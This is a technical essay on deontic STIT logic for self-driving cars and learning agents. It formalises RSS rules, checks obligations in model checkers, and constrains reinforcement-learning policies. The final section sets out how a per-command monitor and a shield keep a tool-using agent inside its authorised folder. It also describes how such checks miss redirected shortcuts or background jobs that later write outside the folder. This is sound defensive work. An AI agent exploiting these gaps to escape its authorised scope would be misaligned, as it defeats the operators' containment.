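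m/h ⊨ ⊙[α cstit: A] if and only if every undominated choice of α at m guarantees A.

At m0, yielding is better than going whether β yields (4 against 3) or goes (2 against 0). Yielding is therefore α's only undominated choice, and it guarantees that no collision follows, so ⊙[α cstit: X ¬collision] is true at m0. Because the undominated choices depend only on the moment, the formula is true on every history through m0. This includes hc, where both cars go and collide, so α violates its obligation there.

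If the value of "α goes, β yields" rises from 3 to 5, neither of α's choices dominates the other, because going is better if β yields and yielding is better if β goes. Together the two choices leave every history open, so both guarantee only what is already settled. α therefore no longer has an obligation to avoid a collision, although the values of the collision and of yielding have not changed.

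β still ought to yield, since this gives 4 rather than 2 if α yields, and 5 rather than 0 if α goes. If α could count on β to do its duty, going would be the better choice. But dominance compares α's choices against everything that β *can* do, including what β ought not to do. The example also separates two senses of "ought" that Horty distinguishes. It would be best if α passed, so in one sense this ought to happen. It does not follow that α ought to see to it, because α cannot do so alone.

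The definition assumes that an undominated choice exists, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many choices. If a car could always brake slightly earlier, and earlier were always slightly better, every choice would be dominated, and the car would trivially be obliged to do everything. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) avoids this with a longer clause. The clause requires that for every choice that fails to guarantee A, there is a strictly better choice that guarantees A, and that every choice at least as good as that better one also guarantees A.

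### What "ought" implies

With finitely many choices, α always has an undominated one. If α ought to see to A, that choice guarantees A, so α is able to see to A. This is one version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* distinguishes ten, and some of them give different results for the junction. One requires that the agent be able to refrain from doing its duty, which α can do by going, since it then doesn't prevent a collision. A stronger one requires *control*, the ability to guarantee either the outcome or its opposite. α cannot guarantee a collision, because β might yield. On this version, α would have no duty to avoid a collision, which suggests that control is too strong a requirement.

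The dominance ought also has the opposite fault, because every choice guarantees what is settled, and so α "ought" to see to it that two and two make four. Van Berkel and Lyon define a deliberative ought that adds a clause, as dstit does, requiring that the outcome is not settled.

Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation:

P[α cstit: A] = ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A].

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that α can ensure A without violating an obligation, but the formula is weaker. It is true whenever some undominated choice leaves open a history on which A is true. With the first set of values, P[α cstit: X β-has-passed] is true at m0 because β could pass if α yields, although α cannot ensure that β passes. To say that α is permitted to *ensure* A, one has to write P[α cstit: [α cstit: A]]. Rong and Ding find the same ambiguity in the legal notion of a privilege. An author's privilege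 of publishing a paper could mean that she has no duty to prevent its publication, or that she is permitted to see to it that the paper is published.

### Obligations under a condition

The conditional obligation ⊙([α cstit: A]/B) means that, given B, α ought to see to it that A. To evaluate it, one discards the histories on which B is false, drops any choice with no histories left, and compares the remaining choices by the values of their remaining histories. The obligation holds if every choice undominated in this comparison guarantees A.

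Conditional obligations can specify what an agent ought to do once it has decided to break a rule. Suppose α has a third move in the first set of values, creeping into the junction, worth 3 if β yields and 1 if β goes. Yielding still dominates, so α ought to yield. If α enters the junction anyway, only going and creeping remain, and creeping dominates, so α ought to creep. Both obligations follow from one set of values, whereas the gentle murderer example needed two violation propositions.

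A conditional obligation differs from an ordinary "if … then" statement. In the version with two moves and the value 5, α ought to enter given that β yields, because 5 is more than 4. But the ordinary conditional "if β yields, then α ought to enter" is false on hα, because β yields there and α has no unconditional obligation.

A condition about the joint outcome can produce a misleading obligation. Suppose an engineer asks what α ought to do *given that there is no collision next*. This condition discards the history on which both cars go, and with it the risk that α should have weighed. The only comparison left is between 5 and 4, so α ought to go, even though going is the only choice that can lead to a collision. Conditions about α's own move or about β's do not cause this problem.

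### Formalizing the rules of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua at Mobileye, which develops driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a mathematical model of what every self-driving car must do to count as safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars that follow the model do not collide, considering only motion along the lane. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead study what the RSS rules oblige and permit a car to do. They formalize four of the six rules and leave out those on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents where possible, which they consider too vague.

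Rule 1 is not to hit anyone from behind. If φ stands for "there is a collision with the car ahead", the rule has two plausible forms:

- ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ], the duty to ensure that there is no such collision;
- ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]], the duty to refrain from deliberately bringing one about.

Once a collision is inevitable, the duty to ensure safety lapses because nobody can meet it, while the duty to refrain remains and any choice satisfies it. Over a long horizon, usually no single action guarantees safety. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the car would then keep violating the duty to ensure safety. By their own definition, however, an obligation that the car cannot meet does not exist, so the specification fails without the car violating anything.

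They consider the second form's permissiveness useful because a faster, lower-level controller can prevent the collisions it allows. At the junction, however, the second form is too permissive. α never guarantees a collision by itself, so it could drive straight into β without breaking the rule. A better solution is to keep the first form but shorten its horizon, so that in every round α ought to ensure that no collision happens next. If α does this every time, it never collides.

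Rule 2 forbids reckless cut-ins. The published formula obliges the car to ensure that, always, if there is a cut-in of either kind, it is not reckless. The "if" clause is redundant, so the formula amounts to a duty never to cut in recklessly.

Rule 3 is that right of way is given, not taken. Let p mean that α proceeds through the conflict area. α takes the right of way if p is true and not everyone has given way. So a natural formula for the prohibition is

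⊙[α cstit: ¬p ∨ everyone else gives way].

Suppose α is sliding on a wet road, so that p is settled. If the formula held, every undominated choice would guarantee the disjunction. Since ¬p is true on no history, each of those choices would have to guarantee that everyone else gives way, and α would have a duty to *make* them do so. Unless their giving way is already settled, no choice of α's can guarantee it, so the formula is false at that moment. If an engineer requires the formula everywhere, no model containing such a moment can meet the specification.

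Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace it with what they call a more passive duty. With g for "α has been granted the right of way", it is

⊙[α cstit: G(¬g → ¬p)].

This does not solve the problem, because ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the same proof gives the sliding car a duty to ensure that it has the right of way. The refraining form, a duty not to *deliberately* proceed without the right of way, works better. It requires nothing of a car that is sliding anyway. It also forbids α to enter after a refusal, provided the others grant or refuse the right of way before α moves.

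If the cars only obey prohibitions, they may never move. With the first set of values, β ought to yield too, and if the same comparison applies in every round, two dutiful cars wait forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty for the group of all agents to ensure that somebody has the right of way. If giving way just means yielding, the cars satisfy this duty by yielding to each other, and nobody moves. The group needs a duty to let someone pass, and whether it has one depends on the values. Because the group includes every agent, its undominated joint moves are the most valuable ones. When α's passing is worth 3, the group ought to wait. When it is worth 5, the group ought to let α pass and β ought to yield. But α has no individual duty to go, which shows that a group's duty need not give each member a duty to play its part.

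Rule 6 allows assertive driving. A car that wants to change lanes need not wait for a perfect gap, because cars that always did so would block traffic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat this as a permission, since a car may still choose to drive defensively. Let "waits" mean that α does not proceed until it has been granted the right of way. The rule is then

P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: α waits]]/α wants to change lanes).

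But rule 3 removes this permission. Under it, every undominated choice guarantees that α never proceeds without the right of way. If other cars always grant the right of way at least one step before α moves, every such choice guarantees that α waits. So when α wants to change lanes, it must deliberately wait unless its waiting is already settled. To leave room for assertive driving, an engineer would have to weaken rule 3, perhaps by counting a driver who can comfortably slow down as having given way.

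### Obligations over time

If α ought to ensure that φ is true next, does it follow that at the next moment α ought to ensure φ? The formula would be

⊙[α cstit: Xφ] → X⊙[α cstit: φ].

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that this is not valid, and hc is a simple counterexample. At m0, α ought to ensure that there is no collision next, but both α and β go. At the next moment the cars have collided. No choice can undo this, so α has no duty to ensure that there is no collision.

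The counterexample depends on α's acting badly. Let a* mean that α's present choice is undominated. The following pattern is valid:

⊙[α cstit: Xφ] ∧ a* → X⊙[α cstit: φ].

The printed proof notes that α's choice guarantees Xφ, infers that φ is true at the next moment on the actual history h, and stops there. But the obligation requires more, namely that every undominated choice at the next moment guarantees φ. The condition of no choice between undivided histories supplies the missing step:

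1. Let K be α's choice at m on the history h, and let m′ be the next moment on h. Since K is undominated, Xφ is true on every history in K.
2. Every history through m′ is still undivided from h at m, so α cannot choose between them at m. All the histories through m′ therefore belong to K.
3. So φ is true at m′ on every history through m′. Every choice at m′ guarantees φ, including every undominated one.

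Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the second step themselves in the proof of a later lemma. The completed proof also shows that the pattern is weak. By step 3, φ is *settled* at m′, so the obligation that carries over is one that α can no longer break. A deliberative ought would not carry over. Their pattern for "eventually" is weak in the same way. Under that pattern, an agent who ought to ensure Fφ, acts well, and cannot have φ now still ought to ensure Fφ next, but by then it is settled that φ will come about.

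People expect duties that persist to work differently. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If she does not go today, she ought to go tomorrow, and she is still free not to. They derive this only for models in which all the agent's undominated choices guarantee the second option whenever the agent has put off the first and can still guarantee the second, an assumption that already contains the conclusion.

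In this theory, the values determine an agent's duties anew at every moment. In the 2020 paper's overtaking example, a car ought to stay behind a slower one because passing would take it into the oncoming lane. If it pulls out anyway, the comparison at the next moment gives it a new duty to get back into its lane. This duty doesn't need a separate rule, as long as the values are chosen so that they produce it.

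The two-car example shows how this can go wrong. The values so far depend only on the first round, so if both cars yield, every history through m1 is worth 4. α then has no duty at m1 to avoid a collision, although the situation on the road is the same as before. One remedy is to award the table's value in every round, multiply it by a fixed factor below 1 for each round of delay, and add up the results. Colliding after one round of waiting is then worth 4, and every other history through m1 is worth more. Yielding dominates at m0 and, by the same calculation, at every later moment of waiting.

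### Good values and bad ones

Values are easy to get wrong, and the logic derives obligations from them whether or not they are right. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which uses expected values, a learning agent *has* an obligation if its optimal policy satisfies it, and *meets* its obligations if it acts optimally. By this standard, a car that acts optimally on bad values meets its obligations. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed a few values in a model of a highway controller, refusing to yield became one of its best actions. The controller gained permission to drive aggressively and lost its obligation to avoid a collision at the next step.

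An analysis of this kind is therefore more useful for exposing a controller's values than for justifying them. A designer may not see what a table of weights implies, but will notice if the analysis shows that the car has no duty to avoid a crash.

### When neither choice dominates

Dominance uses only the order of the values and needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows how likely β is to yield. But because only the order matters, a worse collision makes no difference. If the collision is worth −100 instead of 0, and α's passing is worth 5, there is still no obligation either way.

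Dominance more often produces no obligation when the horizon is long. Suppose a history is worth 3 if α passes, 2 if β passes, 0 if they collide and 4 if they wait for ever. If both cars yield now, they may still collide later, so some histories after yielding are worth less than the 3 that α gets by going. Yielding therefore no longer dominates, and α is no longer obliged to yield. α could avoid that later collision by yielding again, but dominance does not take into account what α could do later.

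*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) uses probabilities instead, deriving obligations from the actions with the highest expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. The Miners' Puzzle is one test case. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and the water is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. No option dominates another. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine, so one ought to block neither.

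Expected values also determine what α ought to do at the junction. Let p be the probability that β yields, and let α's passing be worth 5. Going is worth 5p on average and yielding 4p + 2(1 − p), so α ought to go if p is more than 2/3. If a collision is worth −100 instead of 0, p must exceed 102/103, or about 99 per cent. The size of the numbers now matters as well as their order, and the engineer has to defend both the −100 and the estimate of p.

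### Ideal choices taken as given

Some duties do not come from the value of outcomes. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, describe two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who ride towards each other on a two-lane road. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they collide. British traffic law obliges both to keep left.

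No set of values that puts safety first yields the duty to keep left through dominance. Keeping left dominates only if it is at least as good for Jade as keeping right *whatever Kai does*. If Kai keeps right, Jade collides with him by keeping left and passes safely by keeping right. Keeping left therefore dominates only if that collision is valued at least as highly as passing safely on the right. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas hope that designers will be able to adjust a system's values automatically to produce the obligations they want. For a rule like this one, the adjustment would produce values that misrepresent how bad a crash is.

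Van Berkel and Lyon therefore leave values out of their "neutral" logic. The modeller specifies directly which histories are ideal for each agent at each moment, subject to three conditions:

- every agent has at least one choice that leaves open only ideal histories;
- no choice mixes ideal histories with others;
- which histories are ideal is the same whatever the agents do at that moment.

An agent ought to see to whatever is true on all its ideal histories. Rong and Ding use the same structure but describe it in legal terms, with some of each agent's actions labelled as allowed. They give each agent its own duties because legal duties usually don't depend on what others are doing at the same time. Their logic can also describe how duties arise and persist. When a buyer accepts an offer for a phone, she brings it about that, at the next moment, she owes the price and the seller owes the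 phone. A borrower with no fixed repayment date owes interest every year until he repays the loan. In a logic of labels, the modeller can represent this by marking non-payment as not allowed in each of those years, without a theorem about how duties carry over from one year to the next.

Van Berkel and Lyon themselves prove that the two approaches validate the same formulas, so defenders of utility can reply that they have lost nothing. The proof turns any model with ideal histories into one with values in which the same formulas are true. One way to assign values that meets its requirements is to count the agents making an ideal choice. For the cyclists, this gives 2 if both keep left, 1 if they collide and 0 if both safely keep right. Keeping left, which the law requires, now dominates. But these numbers measure obedience to the law, and nobody could have found them without knowing the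 law first. The theorem shows that no general principle of obligation in this language separates the two views, though they still differ on where a particular duty comes from.

The defenders have a better reply, which is that values can rank forbidden choices, while labels only divide choices into allowed and forbidden. For a car that is going to enter the junction regardless, going and creeping are both forbidden, and the labels do not determine which is worse. A ranking does, and it also covers situations that no legislator foresaw. Conditional obligation even recovers part of the traffic rule, since Jade ought to keep left given that Kai does. But the law is meant to guide Jade before she knows what Kai will do, and conditional obligation does not explain why she should keep left then.

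Both approaches also rule out conflicts of duty. Each agent has a choice that meets all its obligations, and by independence all the agents can make such choices together. Real rule books can contain conflicts, however. If two traffic rules contradict each other in some situation, no model of either kind makes both true there. This is useful to an engineer looking for contradictions, but a car that encounters one on the road must still choose an action.

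An engineer can combine the two by using legal labels to determine which of α's moves are lawful, and then a conditional ought to compare only those moves by value. With the value 5, dominance alone left α free to go. If α has a legal duty to give way, going is excluded from the comparison, and α ought to yield again even though the value of its passing is unchanged.

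## Checking obligations on controllers and learned policies

When an obligation comes from values, an engineer needs to check both whether the system has the obligation, which depends on its values and the actions open to it, and whether the system meets it, which depends on what its controller does. At the junction, with the values 4, 2, 3 and 0, α ought to ensure that there is no collision at the next step. A controller that yields meets this obligation and one that goes violates it, but α has the obligation either way. If α's passing is worth 5, α no longer has the obligation, and a controller that always yields avoids collisions without being obliged to.

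An ordinary temporal-logic checker can test whether a controller does what a formula requires if one first deletes every action the controller would not take. To determine whether a system is obligated to satisfy the formula, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas devised what they describe as the first model-checking algorithm for Horty's logic.

### From an automaton to an obligation

Engineers usually describe a controller as a finite graph rather than an infinite tree. A *stit automaton* is such a graph, whose transitions each have an action and a numerical weight. Several transitions from a state may share an action, because the action's result is uncertain. The automaton also has an accumulation function, which turns the infinite sequence of weights along a path into one number. Unrolling the automaton from a state gives a tree of moments, in which each path is a history and the accumulated number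 is that history's value.

The accumulation function may be a discounted sum, a long-run average or the smallest weight on the path. The smallest weight suits a measure such as time to collision, where a drive is judged by how close it came to a crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that with discounted sums and long-run averages, the obligations at a state are the same however the system got there. With the smallest weight, they can depend on the earlier path. Suppose a car has just come within half a second of a crash. No history from then on can be worth more than 0.5, so a choice that keeps the car five seconds from a crash ties with one that keeps it one second away. The car therefore loses its obligation to keep the larger margin.

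To check whether α ought to see to A at a given state, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. For each action available at the state, it builds a copy of the automaton in which α must take that action first and is free afterwards.
2. It computes the lowest and the highest value of any path through each copy.
3. It discards an action if some other action's lowest value is above this action's highest.
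4. For each remaining action, it asks an ordinary checker whether A is true on every path through that action's copy. If the answer is always yes, α has the obligation.

For discounted sums, step 2 uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors. This gives the highest value, and a second run with all the weights negated gives the lowest. For the smallest weight, step 2 needs to check only the finitely many paths that enter a simple cycle and repeat it forever. If A means that α deliberately sees to something, step 4 also checks that the outcome is not settled.

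Step 3 departs from Horty's definition of dominance when one interval ends where the other begins. Suppose one action's values run from 0 to 3 and another's from 3 to 4. No value of the first action is higher than any value of the second, so the second strictly dominates by Horty's definition. The published test keeps both actions because it requires the second's lowest value to be above the first's highest, so it could miss an obligation. To fix this, the test should also discard the lower action when those two values are equal, unless both intervals consist of the same single number.

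### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm in Python, using the model checker nuXmv for step 4, and tried it on a highway controller adapted from a 2004 paper by Alain Girault. The controller lets a car merge, cruise and leave. If every car uses it, no cars collide, and each car either completes its trip or safely gives up before entering. The automaton has states for these stages and one for a collision. Cars without the controller may drive recklessly, so a collision can follow almost any state, though not the one in which the car has given up.

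They began with three "missions": some path gets onto the highway, some path reaches the exit within four steps, and some path never includes a collision. All three hold. But following such a path may require the other drivers to cooperate, and the CTL requirement for the Gigamax had the same problem. They concede in a footnote that ATL might be more appropriate.

Except where it has given up, α has no obligation to ensure that there is never a collision, or even that there is none at the next step. This is because any action may end in a crash if another driver is reckless.

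This explanation does not quite fit the published automaton, where a crash results from a separate action of α's called *collide*. On a literal reading, α could avoid the crash by taking a different action, and the weights would determine whether it ought to. The definition of a stit automaton also does not allow two actions to lead from one state to the same next state, so a model in which every action risks a crash needs a separate crash state for each action.

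The study also tested permissions. In one case, the car is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. It is permitted to reach the exit within four steps, but this means only that at least one of its best actions leaves an early exit possible. The rule on assertive driving gave a stranger result. At the point of merging, α is permitted not to deliberately wait for the right of way, whatever the weights are. This is because α happens to wait on every path from that state, so its waiting is already settled and nobody can bring it about deliberately.

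Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then modified the automaton. α can now merge civilly, which commits it to yielding later, or uncivilly, which lets it refuse. They also removed most of the transitions to the collision state because they assumed that the other car normally drives carefully. A collision now happens only if α refuses to yield and β is aggressive. The table gives the results at the point of merging.

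| Formula | Original automaton | Modified, yielding valued highly | Modified, refusing also among the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ought to ensure that there is no collision next | false | true | false |
| α is permitted not to wait deliberately | true, trivially | false | true |
| α is permitted to ensure deliberately that it does not wait | false | false | true |

The obligation appears in the middle column because yielding now guarantees safety for one step and its weight makes it the only undominated action. In the last column, changing only the weights removes the obligation. The two permissions are meant to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, but in the modified automaton α can only yield or refuse, so under any weights either both permissions hold or neither does. A designer who wants to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving has to give α an intermediate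 move, such as creeping forward.

In the modified model, if civil cruising is the best action after a civil merge, every best history keeps the ambulance on the highway for at least one more step. If the deadline is short enough, the ambulance therefore loses its permission to leave early.

All these results concern what the car ought to do or is permitted to do. The automaton leaves every action available to the car, so the study does not show how a car with this controller would drive.

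### "No collision, given no collision"

In the original automaton, one conditional obligation fails that looks like a tautology:

⊙([α cstit: G ¬collision]/G ¬collision).

It means that, given that there is never a collision, α ought to ensure that there is never one. The condition only restricts which histories count when α's actions are compared. For the obligation to hold, each of the best actions must still guarantee safety on *all* its histories, including those the condition excluded. No action does so, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group. The result rests on this argument from the definition because their algorithm for conditional obligations accepts only conditions that can be decided in a fixed number of steps, and "there is never a collision" cannot be.

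Another definition of conditional obligation could give a different answer. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present theirs as part of Horty's logic. Sun (2011), in *Conditional Ought, a Game Theoretical Perspective*, attributes the same way of comparing choices to Horty and discusses two alternatives. Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga first restrict each choice to the histories on which the condition is true. If only these restricted choices have to guarantee A, then "A, given A" cannot fail. Sun keeps the choices whole but does not rank two of them if the other agents have a move under which only one of the two can meet the condition.

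The junction separates all three definitions. Let both the condition and the required outcome be that there is no collision next:

| Definition | α's passing is worth 3 | α's passing is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shea-Blymyer and Abbas | true | false |
| Sun | false | false |
| Kooi and Tamminga | true | true |

The first definition again leaves only the comparison in which β yields. There, yielding beats going by 4 to 3 in the first column but loses by 4 to 5 in the second. Under Sun's definition, α's two moves are not comparable, because if β goes, only yielding can meet the condition. Both moves therefore count as best, and going does not guarantee safety. The formula also fails under Sun's definition in the highway model, because no action as a whole guarantees safety there. So the failure depends on the definition, but the definition that avoids it makes the obligation empty, since even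 a car that goes would satisfy it.

Sun changed Horty's ranking for a different reason, namely that it can be cyclic. Suppose α has three choices, and each pair can be compared in only one case, a different one for each pair. The second choice may then beat the first, the third the second, and the first the third. Every choice is then dominated, so α ought to do everything, as with the car that could always brake slightly earlier. Sun's stricter ranking prevents this. It also removes the perverse duty to go, given that there is no collision, which arises when passing is worth 5. In the table's first column, however, α no longer has a conditional duty to avoid a collision, even though yielding is the better move in every case.

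### The other car as an agent and as chance

The algorithm avoids Sun's cycles because it gives each action a single interval covering all its histories, and comparisons between such intervals cannot form a cycle. But pooling the histories this way loses some obligations.

Suppose α's automaton represents β's moves as uncertainty about the results of α's own actions. With the first set of values, yielding leads to 4 or 2, giving the interval [2, 4], and going leads to 3 or 0, giving [0, 3]. The intervals overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions. Since going may lead to a collision, α has no obligation to avoid one according to the algorithm. Under Horty's definition α has this obligation, because yielding is better whichever move β makes.

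Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019) makes the same point with a student who does not know which of two professors will examine her. Studying is better than slacking under either professor, but when the histories for both professors are pooled, not every history in which she studies is better than every history in which she slacks. The course notes call the pooled comparison a little too cautious.

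The pooled test can yield false permissions, which are more dangerous in a safety analysis than missing ones. Any action it discards would also be discarded in a case-by-case comparison, so every obligation it yields is correct. But it may keep actions that it should discard, and each extra action can add permissions. At the junction, it would yield a permission for α to enter, which is false when β counts as an agent.

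For several agents, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take the product of the agents' automata. Each action of the product is a joint move by all the agents, so step 1 isolates joint moves, step 3 compares them, and the algorithm finds the group's duties. When α's passing is worth 5, the algorithm outputs the group's obligation to let α pass, which an engineer might mistake for α's own duty.

A small change gives the right result. One isolates each joint first move and computes its interval, as in the product, but compares only α's moves, separately for each move of β's. One of α's moves is dominated by another if, for every move of β's, the other's lowest value is at least as high as its own highest value and, for at least one move of β's, the two intervals are not the same single number. The last step still checks A on every path that α's remaining moves leave open. With the values 4, 2, 3 and 0,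 this method discards going and finds the obligation. It requires a computation for every joint move instead of one for each of α's moves.

The other way to drop β as an agent is to treat its choice as random. If β yields with probability p whatever α does, α's expected value is 2 + 2p for yielding and 3p for going. Since p is at most 1, yielding is better whatever the value of p, so α is again obligated to yield and p need not be estimated.

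But a model learned from traffic data would have a separate probability for each of α's moves. Suppose other drivers yield 95 per cent of the time when α goes and 10 per cent of the time when it yields. Going is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and yielding is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. Now α ought to go, although the values are the same as before, because other drivers are careful enough to yield when it pushes in.

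Comparing the moves case by case avoids this because it holds β's move fixed while α's varies, but this is correct only if β's move does not depend on α's. Notes from Ruhr University Bochum illustrate the opposite mistake with another student. She is better off having slacked whether she passes or fails, but studying makes her more likely to pass. With the probabilities in the notes, studying is worth 3.2 on average and slacking 2.4. In the car example, if β brakes after seeing α coming, the two cars are not moving at the same time, and the model should let β move second.

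### Building a finite model of a learned agent

Someone has to build a finite model before a checker can verify a neural network, because the network is not a finite automaton. The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, a probability for each result of each action, and a reward for each state. A *policy* chooses an action in every state, and the learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

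*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a STIT logic that compares actions by expected value instead of dominance. An action is optimal at a moment if no other action has a higher expected value, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Outcomes are formulas of PCTL, a version of CTL with probabilities. For example, P≥0.75[G ¬playground] means that the agent stays away from a playground with probability at least 0.75.

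An obligation that depends only on the present action is too weak for an agent that will follow its policy indefinitely. They therefore added a *strategic* ought, which is true when every optimal policy guarantees the formula. If always yielding is the only optimal policy at the junction, α has a strategic obligation never to collide, although no single move guarantees that it never will.

Their checker finds an optimal policy by value iteration, deletes every transition that the policy does not use, and passes the remaining model to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. If several policies are optimal, it picks one, so it can report an obligation that does not hold under another optimal policy. Such ties arise easily. For example, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) found two equally good policies in a test model with six states.

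The largest trial used a cart that must balance a pole. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked twenty formulas on a finite model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, compiled from recorded runs of a random policy. In the cases they list, checking whether the agent had some strategy that guaranteed a formula took 47 to 63 seconds, and checking whether it had an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds. Checking obligations was faster because only the transitions of one policy were left to examine.

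The trial timed the checker and did not measure how closely the model matched the cart. It also covered only the model's optimal policy. To find out whether a particular trained network meets the obligation, a developer would keep only the action the network chooses in each state of the model, then check the PCTL formula on the resulting model. A network that has not learned the optimal policy may fail to meet its obligation.

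### Changing a policy until it complies

A developer may have to decide what to do when the best policy breaks a rule. In the 2024 paper, a drone carries a transplant organ to a hospital in high wind. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 in every other cell. Each move succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The shortest route passes a playground. The drone ought to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, but the best policy for the mission almost never avoids it.

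Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep the rewards fixed and adjust the policy. They compute how a small change in each action probability would affect the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected reward. If the chance is below 0.75, they change the policy to raise that chance. Otherwise, they change the policy to raise the expected reward. The chance settled around 0.75 and the expected reward near 120, compared with 142 for the unrestricted policy. When they always used the average of the two directions of change instead, the chance rose close to 1, but the expected reward was just under 110.

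Alternatively, a *shield* can block forbidden actions while the agent runs, but the agent may meanwhile learn a policy that is unsafe without it. In 24 random grid worlds, an agent that did not know the rewards in advance had to avoid valuable coins with a probability of at least 0.75. When it pursued only reward behind a shield, it never took a forbidden action, but it did not learn to avoid the coins. With the shield removed, its average chance of complying fell below 0.2. When the policy updates also took the obligation into account, the average chance rose and levelled off slightly below 0.75.

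Another experiment tested what the drone ought to do after breaking a rule. The drone must act so that it has a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching a checkpoint at its next step, and if it slips north, it has a new duty to head back to the start. The paper counts the slip as a violation, but a drone that heads for the checkpoint has a 70 per cent chance of getting there, which is all the duty requires. It has met the duty even if the wind blows it off course. It would violate the duty only by choosing a different action.

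The 2025 paper *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* sets the same kind of problem: find the most rewarding policy that satisfies a PCTL formula. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula, then goes through the states one at a time, switching to a more rewarding action if doing so keeps the probability of success high enough. It found the best policy on a four-state model, but on a six-state model it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. Occasional random switches helped it move past such suboptimal policies, but on a harder formula even the best setting succeeded in only 42 of 100 runs.

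A more serious fault is that the algorithm tests the probability of success from the state where it changes the action, whereas the requirement applies from the initial state. Suppose an agent must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.4. From the initial state, it reaches a state s with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. At s, a safe action always reaches the goal, so the overall probability is 0.5. The algorithm may replace this action with a more rewarding one that succeeds with probability 0.4, because that meets the threshold at s. The overall probability then falls to 0.2. The published proof that every policy along the way satisfies the requirement does not account for such cases. Recomputing the probability from the initial state before accepting each change would fix this.

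Both papers define obligations in STIT but do the computation in PCTL. The 2025 paper states that its main theorem does not need "the purely stit machinery" and that it treats other agents as part of the model's uncertainty. A further problem is that obligations derive from the agent's rewards. If the drone's rewards favour the playground route, it has no obligation in this logic to avoid the playground, and changing its policy does not create one.

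The 2025 paper answers by positing two rewards, an explicit one for the mission and an implicit one from which the obligation derives. Nobody writes down the implicit reward, and the paper acknowledges that a logical rule would be needed to specify which histories it should favour. It describes this as a circle that seems to make the implicit reward unnecessary. In practice the engineer supplies the rule directly, which is closer to van Berkel and Lyon's ideal histories than to Horty's derivation of duties from values.

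### "Stay within the authorized scope"

The choice between outcomes, abilities and acts matters for software agents too. Suppose an agent a may edit the files in one folder and nothing else. It can open a file directly or through a shortcut, and another program may redirect the shortcut to a file outside the folder at any time. "Stay within the authorized scope" can then mean three things:

- As an outcome, G in-scope: the agent never edits anything outside the folder.
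- As an ability, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G in-scope: the agent has a strategy that keeps it inside whatever other programs do.
- As an act, [a sstit]G in-scope: the strategy that the agent is following keeps it inside whatever other programs do.

For a single step, the act is [a cstit: X in-scope]. The four possible cases are:

| The agent opens the file | The shortcut | Does it stay in scope? | Could it have guaranteed this? | Did it see to it? |
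|---|---|---|---|---|
| directly | intact | yes | yes | yes |
| directly | redirected | yes | yes | yes |
| through the shortcut | intact | yes | yes | no |
| through the shortcut | redirected | no | yes | no |

The agent has the ability even in the row where it edits the wrong file, so the ability is too weak as a requirement on conduct. It is useful for checking that the task can be done safely at all. Containment requires ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G in-scope, which means that nothing any program does takes the agent outside the folder. Requiring only that the agent have no strategy for leaving, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ¬in-scope, is also too weak. The last row meets this requirement because the agent cannot *guarantee* that it leaves, since the other program may never touch the shortcut, yet the agent does leave.

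A log of edited files is enough to check the outcome, but not to distinguish the agent that opened the file directly from the one that took the shortcut and got lucky. A monitor that inspects each command before it runs can distinguish them if it has a list of the command's possible results. The formula [a cstit: X in-scope] is true exactly when all of those results are in scope. This check requires neither rewards nor a model of the network that chose the command, so it is feasible for language-model agents that act by calling tools. The message-by-message checks in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* are similarly local, although their specifications come from the ATL family and not from STIT.

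Checking one step at a time is not always enough, because a command may be harmless in itself but start a job that the agent cannot stop and that later writes outside the folder. The developer can first use ATL's algorithm to compute the set of states from which the agent can stay in scope permanently. The monitor then acts as a shield, allowing only commands whose possible results all lie in that set.

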